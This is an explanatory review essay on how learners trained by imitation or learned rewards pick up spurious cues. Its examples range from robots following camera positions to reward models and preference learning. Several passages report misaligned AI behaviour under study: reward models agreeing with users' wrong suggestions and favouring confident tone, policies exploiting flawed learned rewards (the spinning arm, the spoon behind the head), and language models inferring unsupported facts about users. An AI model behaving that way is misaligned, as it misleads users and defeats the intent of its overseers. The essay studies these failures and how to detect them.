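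Students may also copy the length of the expert's reasoning without learning when length is useful. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared the number of tokens that 14 models spent on problems with the time people needed to answer them. The expert models spent more tokens on problems that took people longer, with a correlation of 0.64. This relationship broke down in the distilled students, which the paper likens to a cargo cult that imitates only length. The student of Li and colleagues did better, averaging about 4,000 tokens per problem on the easiest of four tests and 16,000 on the hardest. These averages could still hide poor judgement about individual problems.

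The best expert may not be the best teacher if the student copies its style along with its method. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that polished answers from a stronger model often scored higher for quality, but training small models on them could leave those models worse at mathematics than training them on their own answers. The paper attributes this to a style that was harder for the small models to learn. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?* similarly suggests that training on another model's answers can do harm by pushing a model out of the style in which it learned to reason. Qwen models normally lay out their mathematics in a particular format, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from a Llama model that rarely used it.

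### When reward replaces imitation

Rewarding a model for correct answers removes the direct pressure to sound like an expert. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compared a distilled model with one trained by reward alone on the problems of AIME 2024. The distilled model often used words such as "wait" and "maybe", which the other model almost never used. The distilled model can still perform better, as the title indicates, so some of what accompanies those words is probably useful.

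But reward does not prevent a model from tying a useful action to the wrong cue. Yang, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) with a seven-billion-parameter model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, for which searching often helps, and 500 mathematics questions, for which code often helps. The model attempted each question eight times, and training made the attempts with correct final answers more likely. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, then tested the model on mathematics questions with and without the cue.

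| Cue | Search rate, advanced mathematics: without → with cue | Search rate, school mathematics: without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Label naming a web index as the source | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Label reading "reference" | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |
| Request to put the answer between tags | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |

Adding a cue to the test questions raised the search rate by less than two percentage points in models trained without one, so the association came from training. Accuracy was only about one point lower with the web index label, so someone who checked only the final answers would hardly have noticed the useless searches.

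This is mainly the same mistake the apprentice baker made. Searching was a good response to the factual questions, but the model associated it partly with the label. The model learned from its own attempts, but no mathematics question carried the label during training, so it never had a chance to learn that searching was useless there. A learner that acts for itself sees the consequences of its actions, but only in the situations its training includes.

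Even training on mathematics questions with the label might not have removed the useless search. If the model reached the right answer both with and without searching, both attempts would earn the same reward, so training would not favor either and the search could persist, like the actors' ritual.

The researchers also tried the reverse, adding labels associated with programming to the mathematics questions. These labels did not clearly increase the use of Python on factual questions. During training, the model's accuracy had risen from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual questions but had hardly changed on mathematics. Yang and colleagues infer that a shortcut forms only when the model learns to use the tool well, so improving a model may make it more vulnerable.

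Two further experiments help separate the effect of the model's skill from that of the label's meaning. Labels about searching had no clear effect when attached to mathematics questions in training. Labels about programming, attached to factual questions, raised the search rate on mathematics by at most 3.5 points. The label's meaning therefore seems to matter as well as the model's skill. The model learned that meaning in pretraining, which in this case made a false connection easier to learn.

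The evidence about skill is weaker, because the study compared only two tools, and the tasks differed in more than how well the model learned them. Each result also comes from a single training run of 30 steps, including the finding that the shortcut disappeared when the link between cue and search was weak. The request for answer tags raised the search rate on advanced mathematics by 11.7 points when 80 per cent of the training questions containing it were meant for searching, but had no such effect when the share was 70 per cent.

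### What pretraining changes

Pretraining gives a model preferences among explanations that fit its demonstrations equally well, and these preferences vary from model to model. Gerigk and colleagues fine-tuned several robot models on the same two LIBERO tasks, each recorded from a different camera position, and then swapped the cameras. The table shows averages over three training runs when the camera positions were furthest apart.

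| Model | Attempted the camera's usual task | Completed the instructed task | Success without swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 62% |
| SmolVLA without robot pretraining | 17% | 4% | 34% |
| SmolVLA with an older image-and-text network | 45% | 4% | 37% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 70% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 66% |

The data were the same, so they cannot explain why the models differed. Size does not explain it either, at least not in the expected direction, because SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5. General ability also does not explain it, because SmolVLA often followed the camera position when the researchers rebuilt it around the image-and-text network with the best average scores on standard tests.

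Pretraining on robot data did seem to help. In another simulated test, the background colour matched the task during training. When the researchers swapped the colours, SmolVLA never followed the background, but the version without robot pretraining always did. But SmolVLA completed only 5 per cent of the swapped trials, so it avoided the shortcut without learning to follow the instruction reliably.

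SmolVLA's resistance to misleading cues also weakened when there were two of them. On a real robot, the researchers taught it to put a green cup on the right and a purple cup on the left. When they swapped the colours, it followed the instruction in 77.5 per cent of trials and never followed the colour. They then repeated the training with a blue towel in the background of every demonstration with the purple cup. When they swapped both cues, it followed the instruction in only 47.5 per cent of trials and followed the cues in 27.5 per cent.

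Gerigk and colleagues looked for where the models differed by blocking one source of information at a time at each layer of three networks. In the early layers, the images shifted the planned action towards the task usually paired with the camera. In SmolVLA, the instruction corrected this shift in later layers, but in π0 the correction was weak or in the wrong direction. A model can therefore be influenced by an irrelevant cue in its early layers and still act correctly if the instruction has enough influence in later ones.

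Xing and colleagues cite π0.5's carefully controlled training data, in which developers held some features fixed and varied others, to support their advice on collecting recordings. But after fine-tuning on two tasks with different camera positions, π0.5 followed the camera in every swapped trial. The well-chosen data from its first stage of training did not prevent it from relying on a coincidence in the fine-tuning data.

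Pretraining does bring useful skills. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 to pick up a cup with a real robot, then asked it to pick up a cube or a basketball, neither of which was in the fine-tuning data. It succeeded in five of ten trials with the cube and six of ten with the basketball. In four of the five failures with the cube, it reverted to the task it was fine-tuned on, so its overall success rate evidently understates how well it could handle new objects.

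The evidence is less clear for the largest language models. Tang and colleagues found that larger models rely more on false cues in prompts, but that was in 2023. The fine-tuning and tool-use experiments used open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the strongest models of 2026. These results show that pretraining doesn't always prevent these faults, but not how often the strongest models have them.

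A pretrained robot model may need only a few extra demonstrations if they show other tasks in the same scene. For each scene, Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of the main task and zero, one or two of each alternative task. In 40 trials across four alternative tasks, the model succeeded 3 times with no demonstrations of them, 8 times with one of each and 22 times with two. The gain was uneven, and the model succeeded at one task in only two of ten trials even with two demonstrations. But even two demonstrations of a different task provide evidence that the scene does not determine what to do, which more demonstrations of the main task cannot provide.

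## How do few demonstrations distort the values a learner infers?

The robots that followed the camera position instead of the instruction had tied their actions to the wrong cue. A program that tries to infer the expert's goal can make the new waiter's mistake and pursue the wrong goal, because a few demonstrations usually fit many goals.

### From behaviour to a goal

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each situation, and a program searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total score. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program is given an expert's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make this behaviour the best choice. Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for doing this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

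A goal can guide a learner in situations that nobody demonstrated, such as the waiter's empty jug. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore describes inverse reinforcement learning as more generalisable than mimicking actions.

Ng and Russell called the main difficulty degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* mentions the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere. Every behaviour then earns the same total, so the expert's behaviour is as optimal as any other. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. The ambiguity is harmful when reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well favour different behaviour in other situations.

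Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, but the reward function with the widest margin may not be the expert's.

### The laptop and the rug

Suppose a person guides a robot carrying coffee past a desk, with a laptop to the left of the robot's path and a rug to the right. In every demonstration, the person steers the robot one metre to the right to protect the laptop. This also takes the robot one metre onto the rug, but the person does not care about the rug.

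Let the reward for swerving *x* metres to the right be

w₁x + w₂x − x²/2.

Here w₁ is the value of each metre away from the laptop, w₂ is the value of each metre onto the rug, and the last term is the cost of the detour. The best swerve is the point where going further would cost as much as it gained, which is x = w₁ + w₂. The person always chose one metre, so the demonstrations imply that

w₁ + w₂ = 1.

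The person's own weights are 1 and 0, but 0 and 1 fit equally well, and so do 3 and −2. If the learner picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, as in the example of the cup and the bowl, both weights are 0.5. The robot then gives the rug as much weight as the safety of the laptop. The table shows how far to the right it swerves when someone rearranges the room.

| Arrangement | Best swerve | With the person's weights | With the learned weights |
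|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop on the left, rug on the right | w₁ + w₂ | 1 m | 1 m |
| Laptop on the left, no rug | w₁ | 1 m | 0.5 m |
| No laptop, rug on the right | w₂ | 0 m | 0.5 m |
| Laptop and rug both on the left | w₁ − w₂ | 1 m | 0 m |

In the last arrangement, the robot carries the coffee straight past the laptop because the value of staying near the rug cancels the value of avoiding the laptop. Testing on held-out demonstrations from the original room would not have revealed the problem, because the learned weights predict those demonstrations perfectly.

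A single demonstration without the rug is enough to determine w₁ and w₂. The person again steers one metre to the right, so w₁ must be 1, and w₂ must therefore be 0.

Real demonstrations fit more than two possible explanations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) points out that one demonstration of keeping a cup away from a laptop also fits a person who likes curved paths, or who always happened to keep the cup upright. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) includes a test scene much like the rug example, in which the robot must avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. It compares teaching by moving the robot with teaching by changing the environment, which gives a person another way to separate two objects.

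### A learner that reports its doubt

The robot did not have to commit itself to 0.5 and 0.5. A Bayesian learner considers every pair of weights, gives more probability to those that fit, and reports how widely they are spread. Suppose it starts with a normal distribution for each weight, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and treats the two as independent. Suppose also that the person's hand is slightly unsteady, so that the swerves vary around the best one with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. If they average one metre, the learner reaches these estimates:

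| Demonstrations | Laptop weight | Rug weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 |
| 10 with the rug on the right | 0.50 ± 0.71 | 0.50 ± 0.71 |
| 1,000 with the rug on the right | 0.50 ± 0.71 | 0.50 ± 0.71 |
| 10 with the rug on the right, 1 without it | 0.99 ± 0.10 | 0.01 ± 0.10 |

The first ten demonstrations fix the sum of the weights but give the learner no information about their difference. The learner therefore predicts a swerve of 1.00 ± 0.03 metres in the original room, and of 0 ± 1.41 metres when the laptop and the rug are both on the left. The large uncertainty in the second prediction is a good reason for the robot to stop and ask.

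The learner's reported uncertainty is only as reliable as its model. If the robot's software recognises rugs but not laptops, the learner can attribute the swerve only to the rug. After ten demonstrations, it would report a rug weight of 1.00 ± 0.03, which is wrong despite the narrow margin of error.

A teacher can also leave a weight undetermined by paying no attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by making the probability of a demonstration proportional to

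exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ),

where φᵢ is the total amount of feature *i* in the run, wᵢ is its value to the teacher, and βᵢ is the attention that the teacher gave it. If βᵢ is 0, every value of wᵢ makes the demonstration equally probable. A learner cannot then distinguish a person who does not mind how close the coffee comes to the laptop from one who minds but was busy keeping the cup upright.

Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names the ones it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, naming the feature raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst test runs. Extra demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. The gain is small, and the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature. The method would probably also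 miss the rug, because the robot went the same distance onto it every time.

Instructions in words can rule out the rug more directly. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and asked it which of 19 numbers describing the scene mattered. During training, they added random noise to the other numbers and penalised the reward function if its output changed. In the rug example, any weight on the rug would be penalised, so training would move towards weights of 1 and 0. In simulation, a method that used the instructions without marking the relevant numbers needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as Masked IRL.

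When the instruction was a fragment, such as "Stay away", the language model compared the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person meant, and was right 76.4 per cent of the time. Even the fragment would help in the rug example, because the robot moved towards the rug and away from the laptop.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

These methods assume that people mostly do what serves their goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined what a learner can infer without that assumption. They describe a person using a reward function R for what the person wants and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any reward function, some planner would produce the observed policy,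 so the observer cannot rule out any goal from behaviour alone.

The person steering the robot may want to protect the laptop and be good at steering, or may want to ruin the laptop and always do the opposite of what would ruin it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in every possible room, so the demonstration without the rug cannot distinguish them, although it determined the two weights.

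Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second explanation, even though it seems needlessly complicated. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. An even simpler explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. It requires only a description of the behaviour, which every other explanation must also contain in some form. They acknowledge that the argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

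A learner therefore needs assumptions about people that it cannot get by watching them. A common one is that people usually choose better options and make mistakes at random, which allows for occasional mistakes but not habitual ones. Because the bowler twists after every throw, a learner with this assumption would conclude that the bowler values twisting. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when somebody is being irrational, and infer that people share the kind of assumptions a learner needs. Their result means that more observation cannot replace those assumptions, but it does not rule out inferring goals.

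### Right about the runs, wrong about the goal

An influential line of work infers rewards from comparisons, because people often find it easier to say which of two runs is better than to perform the task. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of two runs, the usual model gives the probability that a person prefers B as

exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Training adjusts the reward function until this formula assigns high probability to the recorded choices. A second program then learns by trial and error to earn as much of the learned reward as it can.

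In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that learning a reward from preferences can fail even with plenty of data. They used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, they took 324 runs by a trained program, varying the share of its actions chosen at random from none to all. Comparing every run with every other gave 52,326 pairs. They used the task's true reward to label the better run in each pair, so the main experiment contained no human error.

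The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one.

| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Learned reward's score for the policy trained on it | Learned reward's score for the policy trained on the true reward | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 | 3.4 | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 | 124.0 | 60.3% | 99.0% |
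| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 | 10.3 | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward does well on held-out data but produces bad behaviour when a program optimises it. The trial-and-error training was not at fault, because it found behaviour that scored well above what people would want under the learned reward.

In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Faster movement had come with slightly higher reward in the recorded runs, so the learned reward slightly favoured speed. The spinning arm moved much faster than anything in those runs, so its speed added far more to the learned reward than reaching the target would.

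The feeding robot moved the spoon past the patient's mouth and behind the head. In simplified form, let *y* be the spoon's distance in metres in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward is −|y|, which is highest at the mouth, but the learned reward was closer to −y. The two are equal whenever the spoon is in front of the face, where it stayed in most of the recorded runs. At 30 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −0.3, but the learned reward is +0.3, which is higher than the 0 for delivering the food.

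Tien and colleagues' conclusion that the fault persists whatever the amount of data is only partly right. As the number of pairs rose from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, success in feeding rose from 6 to 44 and then 60 per cent. In Reacher it rose only from 4 to 10 per cent, and in itch scratching it never exceeded 2 per cent. The 52,326 pairs also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they all came from 324 runs. But more runs of the same kind would still seldom show a spoon behind the head.

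In Reacher, the arm did better as the researchers removed more of the joint angles and speeds that did not affect the true reward from its inputs. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding, because the learned reward misused the spoon's position, which does matter. For itch scratching, adding an input that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch improved performance drastically. The learner already had the measurements needed to work this out, but had failed to combine them.

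Noise in the choices also led to much worse policies, although held-out accuracy stayed high. A simulated person who chose according to the formula above got nearly 3 per cent of the comparisons wrong. Some reward functions that ranked 99.5 per cent of validation pairs correctly produced worse behaviour than others that were trained on less data and ranked 98.5 per cent correctly.

In one feeding experiment, hiding the food from the learned reward function reduced the robot's success rate from 97.3 to 4.0 per cent. The robot still brought the spoon to the patient's mouth, but it spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time, even though it could not see the food either. The learner therefore needed information about the food to infer the goal of the task, although the robot could feed the patient without it.

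The networks were small by 2026 standards, and a program supplied all the preferences. But the gap between −y and −|y| comes from what the runs contained, so something other than those runs would have to lead a larger network to the correct one.

### Why a wrong goal can do more harm than a wrong action

A program trained to copy a good feeder is unlikely to put the spoon behind the patient's head, because the feeder never did. But a program that maximises a learned reward searches for the behaviour that scores highest, which may be the behaviour the learned reward misjudges most.

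Suppose a robot can choose among 1,000 plans. The learned reward scores 990 of them correctly, and the best of these are worth 10. It scores the other ten at 20, although each would do damage and is really worth −50. A test on random plans would find the learned reward right 99 per cent of the time. A clone that usually picks a plan worth 10, but picks a damaging one in every hundred attempts, averages 9.4. A program that maximises the learned reward picks a damaging plan every time and averages −50.

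More thorough optimisation makes a damaging choice more likely. If the program looked at only 20 of the 1,000 plans, picked at random, it would come across a damaging one about 18 per cent of the time. Looking at all 1,000 makes the damage certain. The same selection effect explains why the highest scorers in a group of steady and erratic performers were mostly lucky.

Cloning is still not safer in general, because a clone can drift into situations the expert never met, where a learner with the right goal could recover. Which is safer depends on how wrong the learned reward is and whether the robot can reach the situations that reward overrates. Tien and colleagues tried one penalty for leaving familiar situations, but the policy exploited that too and performed even worse.

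### Still water

Sometimes a learner must infer the reward by asking only about recorded runs, without trying anything new. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks to study this. In three of them, an agent walks to a goal while holding a glass of water, which ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agent stops only at the goal in the recorded runs, still water predicts success, and an agent trained on the learned reward may stand still anywhere.

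The proposed remedy uses a Bayesian network as the reward model. Like the learner in the rug example, the network keeps a range of possible weights. The program asks about the run whose rank would most reduce this uncertainty, and a person compares that run with others until the program has found its place in a complete ranking. In a ranking of 100 runs, each comparison can halve the range of possible positions, so about seven comparisons show how the new run compares with all 100.

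The method had a higher average score than standard preference learning in every task, including 17.7 against 8.7 in a task with lava. Standard training's scores varied far more in that task because it sometimes found the wrong goal. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical evidence is weak, with only five training runs for each method. They also warn that mistaken answers may harm the method. That seems likely, because one wrong comparison can put a run in the wrong place and create many false preferences. Well-chosen questions also cannot help if the agent in the recordings only stops at the goal.

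### The right reward and the wrong goal

A policy can also pursue the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. Chen and colleagues give the example of CoinRun, a video game in which a program earns a reward for collecting a coin. The coin is always on the right during training, so the program can learn to run to the right rather than to collect the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

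Tien and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from reward misidentification by what happens in training. In goal misgeneralisation, the true reward is present throughout training, but the policy learns to pursue something that merely accompanied it. When the runner passes a moved coin, the game's reward still correctly counts this as a failure. In reward misidentification, the reward function itself is wrong, as in Reacher, where the learned reward gave the spinning arm a high score.

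Correcting one fault does not prevent the other. The coffee robot could learn the right weights, 1 and 0, from a demonstration without the rug. If it then practised only in rooms with the rug on the right, its policy could still come to depend on the rug.

### What reward models like in an answer

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People may prefer longer or more confident answers because these are often better, so a reward model can learn to give higher scores for length or confidence even when they don't improve the answer.

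Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them near the top of a standard ranking. They first compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with short and long versions of the right answers, which averaged 171 and 477 words. The oldest model gave long answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

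Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. When both answers were wrong, the models preferred the one that expressed no doubt. The researchers also had the user suggest an answer, but only to questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong suggestion | Agreed with a right suggestion |
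|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (oldest) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Agreement with the user is a harder cue to handle than length, because users are often right. Fein and colleagues removed the part of a model's internal signal associated with agreement, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing useful agreement or causing other problems.

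Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model and subtracted a penalty from its reward for every token it wrote. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Training without the penalty caused neither change, so the penalty was responsible. Shorter answers may also have left out useful reasoning, so the experiment does not show that confidence lowered accuracy.

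A formula that Lamparth and colleagues use shows why even a small bias can matter. Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for departing from the original model. The ideal result makes the probability of each answer proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward / β),

where β is the strength of that penalty. Suppose one answer in ten is originally confident in tone, that tone adds 0.3 to the reward, and β is 0.1. The odds of a confident answer rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, so confident answers go from 10 to 69 per cent of the total. A smaller β would raise the share further.

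Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias or shifted it to another feature. Telling the difference requires examining the answers the language model gives after training. Their survey of 30 published methods found none that reported enough evidence of this kind. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), for example, presents a reward model whose scores hardly change with the length of an answer. By Lamparth and colleagues' argument, this desirable property cannot by itself establish that training will not exploit something else.

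### Guessing what one person values

A reward model usually averages the preferences of many people, but an assistant with a memory also tries to learn what one user wants, often from a few remarks. Suppose a user asks for three vegetarian recipes. The user may be vegetarian, may be expecting a vegetarian guest, or may want to spend less on meat. All three explanations fit the request, but what the assistant should recommend next week depends on which one is true.

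Pretraining can help a language model choose among possible explanations for a demonstration. *From Weights to Words* (2026) reports that language models reliably give reasonable explanations when asked in text why somebody made a choice. A learner could use such knowledge to recognize that people protect laptops more often than they seek out rugs. But an explanation that is reasonable for people in general can still be wrong about a particular user.

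Models often infer more than the evidence supports. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that models infer unreliable facts about users, treat too many of those facts as relevant, and often fail to produce answers that people prefer. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term "epistemic overreach" for cases where a model bases its answer on an assumed preference without saying that it is an assumption. The Bayesian robot avoided this mistake by reporting an uncertainty of ±0.71 with its estimate.

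In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), models given three facts about a user wrote personalised text containing several unsupported claims. They invented more when an attribute was harder to observe. Asking the models to check themselves may not help. An outside judge tended to find the most unsupported inferences in the models that reported the fewest, although with only 12 models this could be due to chance. The five models that accumulated inferences fastest later removed at most 5 per cent of them. A user who once cooked for a vegetarian guest could therefore keep getting vegetarian recipes for months.

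## Which tests reveal that the wrong thing was learned?

Faults in a cloned policy can go unnoticed because the usual check, held-out error, uses recordings of the same expert. These recordings contain the same coincidences as the training data, so a policy that relies on those coincidences can still score well.

### How well do offline scores predict driving?

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how well a network's error on held-out recordings predicts its driving. They trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator and compared each network's mean squared steering error on the recordings with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. The correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. Of two networks with similar errors, one crashed on every trip and the other completed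 most of them.

The researchers left out the half of the networks with the highest errors, which probably weakened the correlation, but an engineer would also choose among the better half. In 12 comparisons of two to four training settings, the setting with the lowest error also produced the best driving in six, compared with about four expected by chance.

Adding recordings from two side cameras raised the correlation to 0.77. A side camera shows roughly what a car would see after turning off course, so these recordings cover some of the situations that a clone's mistakes lead to.

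Closeness to the expert's path is still a poor guide to how well a system drives. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used published results for seven driving systems to compare the average distance between planned and recorded paths with each system's score in a simulator where the traffic reacts. The rank correlation was −0.14, where −1 would mean that systems closer to the recordings always scored higher. (The paper gives −0.36, but the figures it lists give −0.14.) An offline score that also counts collisions, leaving the road and slow progress predicted simulator scores much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. But the system ranked third on this offline score came fifth in the simulator, apparently because it drove too cautiously.

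Offline and simulator scores can disagree even when a policy uses the right cues. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that offline scores often penalise safe alternatives to the expert's action, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. Simulator scores also depend on chance and on the software that turns a planned path into steering.

### Letting the policy act

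The most direct check is to run the policy and see whether a low held-out error goes with a low success rate. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) did this with four kinds of policy on a cheap robot arm that had to drop a green ball into a basket. The policies learned from 12 to 200 demonstrations and made 930 attempts in total. The kind with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of its 110 attempts. That comparison is partly unfair, because the error covered 24 steps for one kind of policy and 100 for another. Within each kind, policies with lower error succeeded more often, but only about as much as the number of demonstrations alone would predict. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, error did not predict success.

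In 96 per cent of the worst policy's attempts, the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure because the operator always moved the arm. The recordings included a pause before the first movement. When Cowling cut these pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70. The policy had probably learned from the pauses that an arm at rest stays at rest, as with the cars that would not start.

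Rollouts are more informative when evaluators note where each attempt fails. After training on 200 demonstrations, two pretrained models, SmolVLA and π0.5, had almost equal held-out errors, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts and π0.5 in 73 per cent. The gap arose because SmolVLA's arm often stayed still. In attempts where the arm started moving, SmolVLA succeeded 71 per cent of the time and π0.5 73 per cent.

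Rollouts require many attempts in a setting where failure does no harm, because a policy that fails one time in four will still succeed ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. They also do not reveal a false cue that still works in the test setting, like the apprentice baker's bell.

### Removing or changing a cue

To find out which cue is responsible, an engineer can hide a suspect input, retrain the policy and run it again. If the retrained policy does better, the input was harmful, as the previous action was in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues. Without retraining, the policy might fail only because it had never run with that input missing. Held-out error is the wrong measure here because it usually rises when an input is removed.

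This test can mislead when an input is both useful and harmful, like the car's speed. It can also miss a cue that has a substitute. If brown tape and a sender's logo both mark the fragile parcels, hiding the tape may not change the policy's behavior, because the policy can use the logo.

An engineer can test a policy by changing one cue while holding everything else fixed, for example by switching on the brake light by hand, swapping two cameras or giving a different instruction. If the action follows an irrelevant cue, or fails to follow a relevant one, the policy has learned the wrong thing. This test requires no retraining and is the closest practical equivalent of the intervention do(X).

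The new value should be one that appeared in the policy's training data, so that a failure can't be due to unfamiliarity. Counting attempts at the wrong task separately from other failures also helps. Kim and colleagues call the rate of such attempts in the swapped-camera test the shortcut degree. A robot that always attempts the right task but never completes it has a success rate of 0 and a shortcut degree of 0.

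Changing one cue to test a learner often changes other things too. Moving a lamp, for example, also moves the shadows. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters something else that matters. The test also covers only the cues that somebody thought to change.

### Benchmarks that change many things

LIBERO-Plus covers more possibilities, with 10,030 versions of the simulated LIBERO tasks that vary seven aspects of them. Recent models score near the maximum on the original tasks but not on the varied ones. The model in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) succeeded in 99.0 per cent of LIBERO trials and 82.5 per cent of LIBERO-Plus trials. The corresponding figures are 98.4 and 80.2 per cent in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), and 96.8 and 80.0 per cent in *RoboSeed* (2026). None of these models had trained on the variations.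 Training on them raised the LIBERO-Plus score of the model in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* to 91.8 per cent, but that score no longer measures how the model handles unfamiliar changes.

Scores vary widely between kinds of change, which the average doesn't show. The table gives the baseline model's scores from *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026).

| What changes | Success rate |
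|---|---|
| Camera position | 48.2% |
| Robot's starting position | 51.4% |
| Image noise | 65.3% |
| Arrangement of objects | 71.3% |
| Wording of the instruction | 91.4% |
| Background | 92.9% |
| Lighting | 96.0% |

Success also depends on the size of the change. The model in *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) succeeded in 90.5 per cent of trials at the easiest of five levels and 56.3 per cent at the hardest.

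The high score for wording doesn't show that the robot follows instructions. According to *SimpleMemVLA*, these trials rephrase the instruction without changing the task. A robot that ignored the instruction and performed the usual task for the scene would do just as well. Detecting that fault requires asking for a different task in the same scene, as Fang and colleagues did.

Low scores are hard to interpret because an unfamiliar camera angle can make a learner fail even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. No general benchmark can include the coincidences in a user's own twenty demonstrations.

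### Starting from a random state

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, look for misleading features in the demonstrations before training the final policy. They repeatedly set the starting state at random and let the expert perform the task. For each feature in the first observation, they test whether any variable in the starting state is statistically related both to that feature and to the expert's actions over the next few steps. If none is, they hide the feature.

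In the car example, a coin toss would decide whether each recording starts with a pedestrian in the road. The pedestrian affects both the picture and the driver's braking, so the learner keeps that part of the picture. The brake light in the first frame is unrelated to anything in the starting state, because there has been no earlier braking, so it is hidden from the learner. Later frames would not work, because the driver may already have braked for the pedestrian, which would link the light to the pedestrian.

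With unlimited demonstrations, the method will almost surely never hide a feature that the expert uses. The proof assumes that the expert follows the same rule throughout, reacts within a set number of steps and uses only features that reflect the underlying state. It also assumes that the starting states cover every possibility and that the probabilities meet a technical condition.

The method may not hide every misleading feature. A pedestrian's shadow depends on where the pedestrian is, so the shadow would pass the test even if the driver never looked at it. A bowl beside a coffee cup is easier to rule out, because the researchers can place the two independently so that the bowl's position is unrelated to where the teacher reaches.

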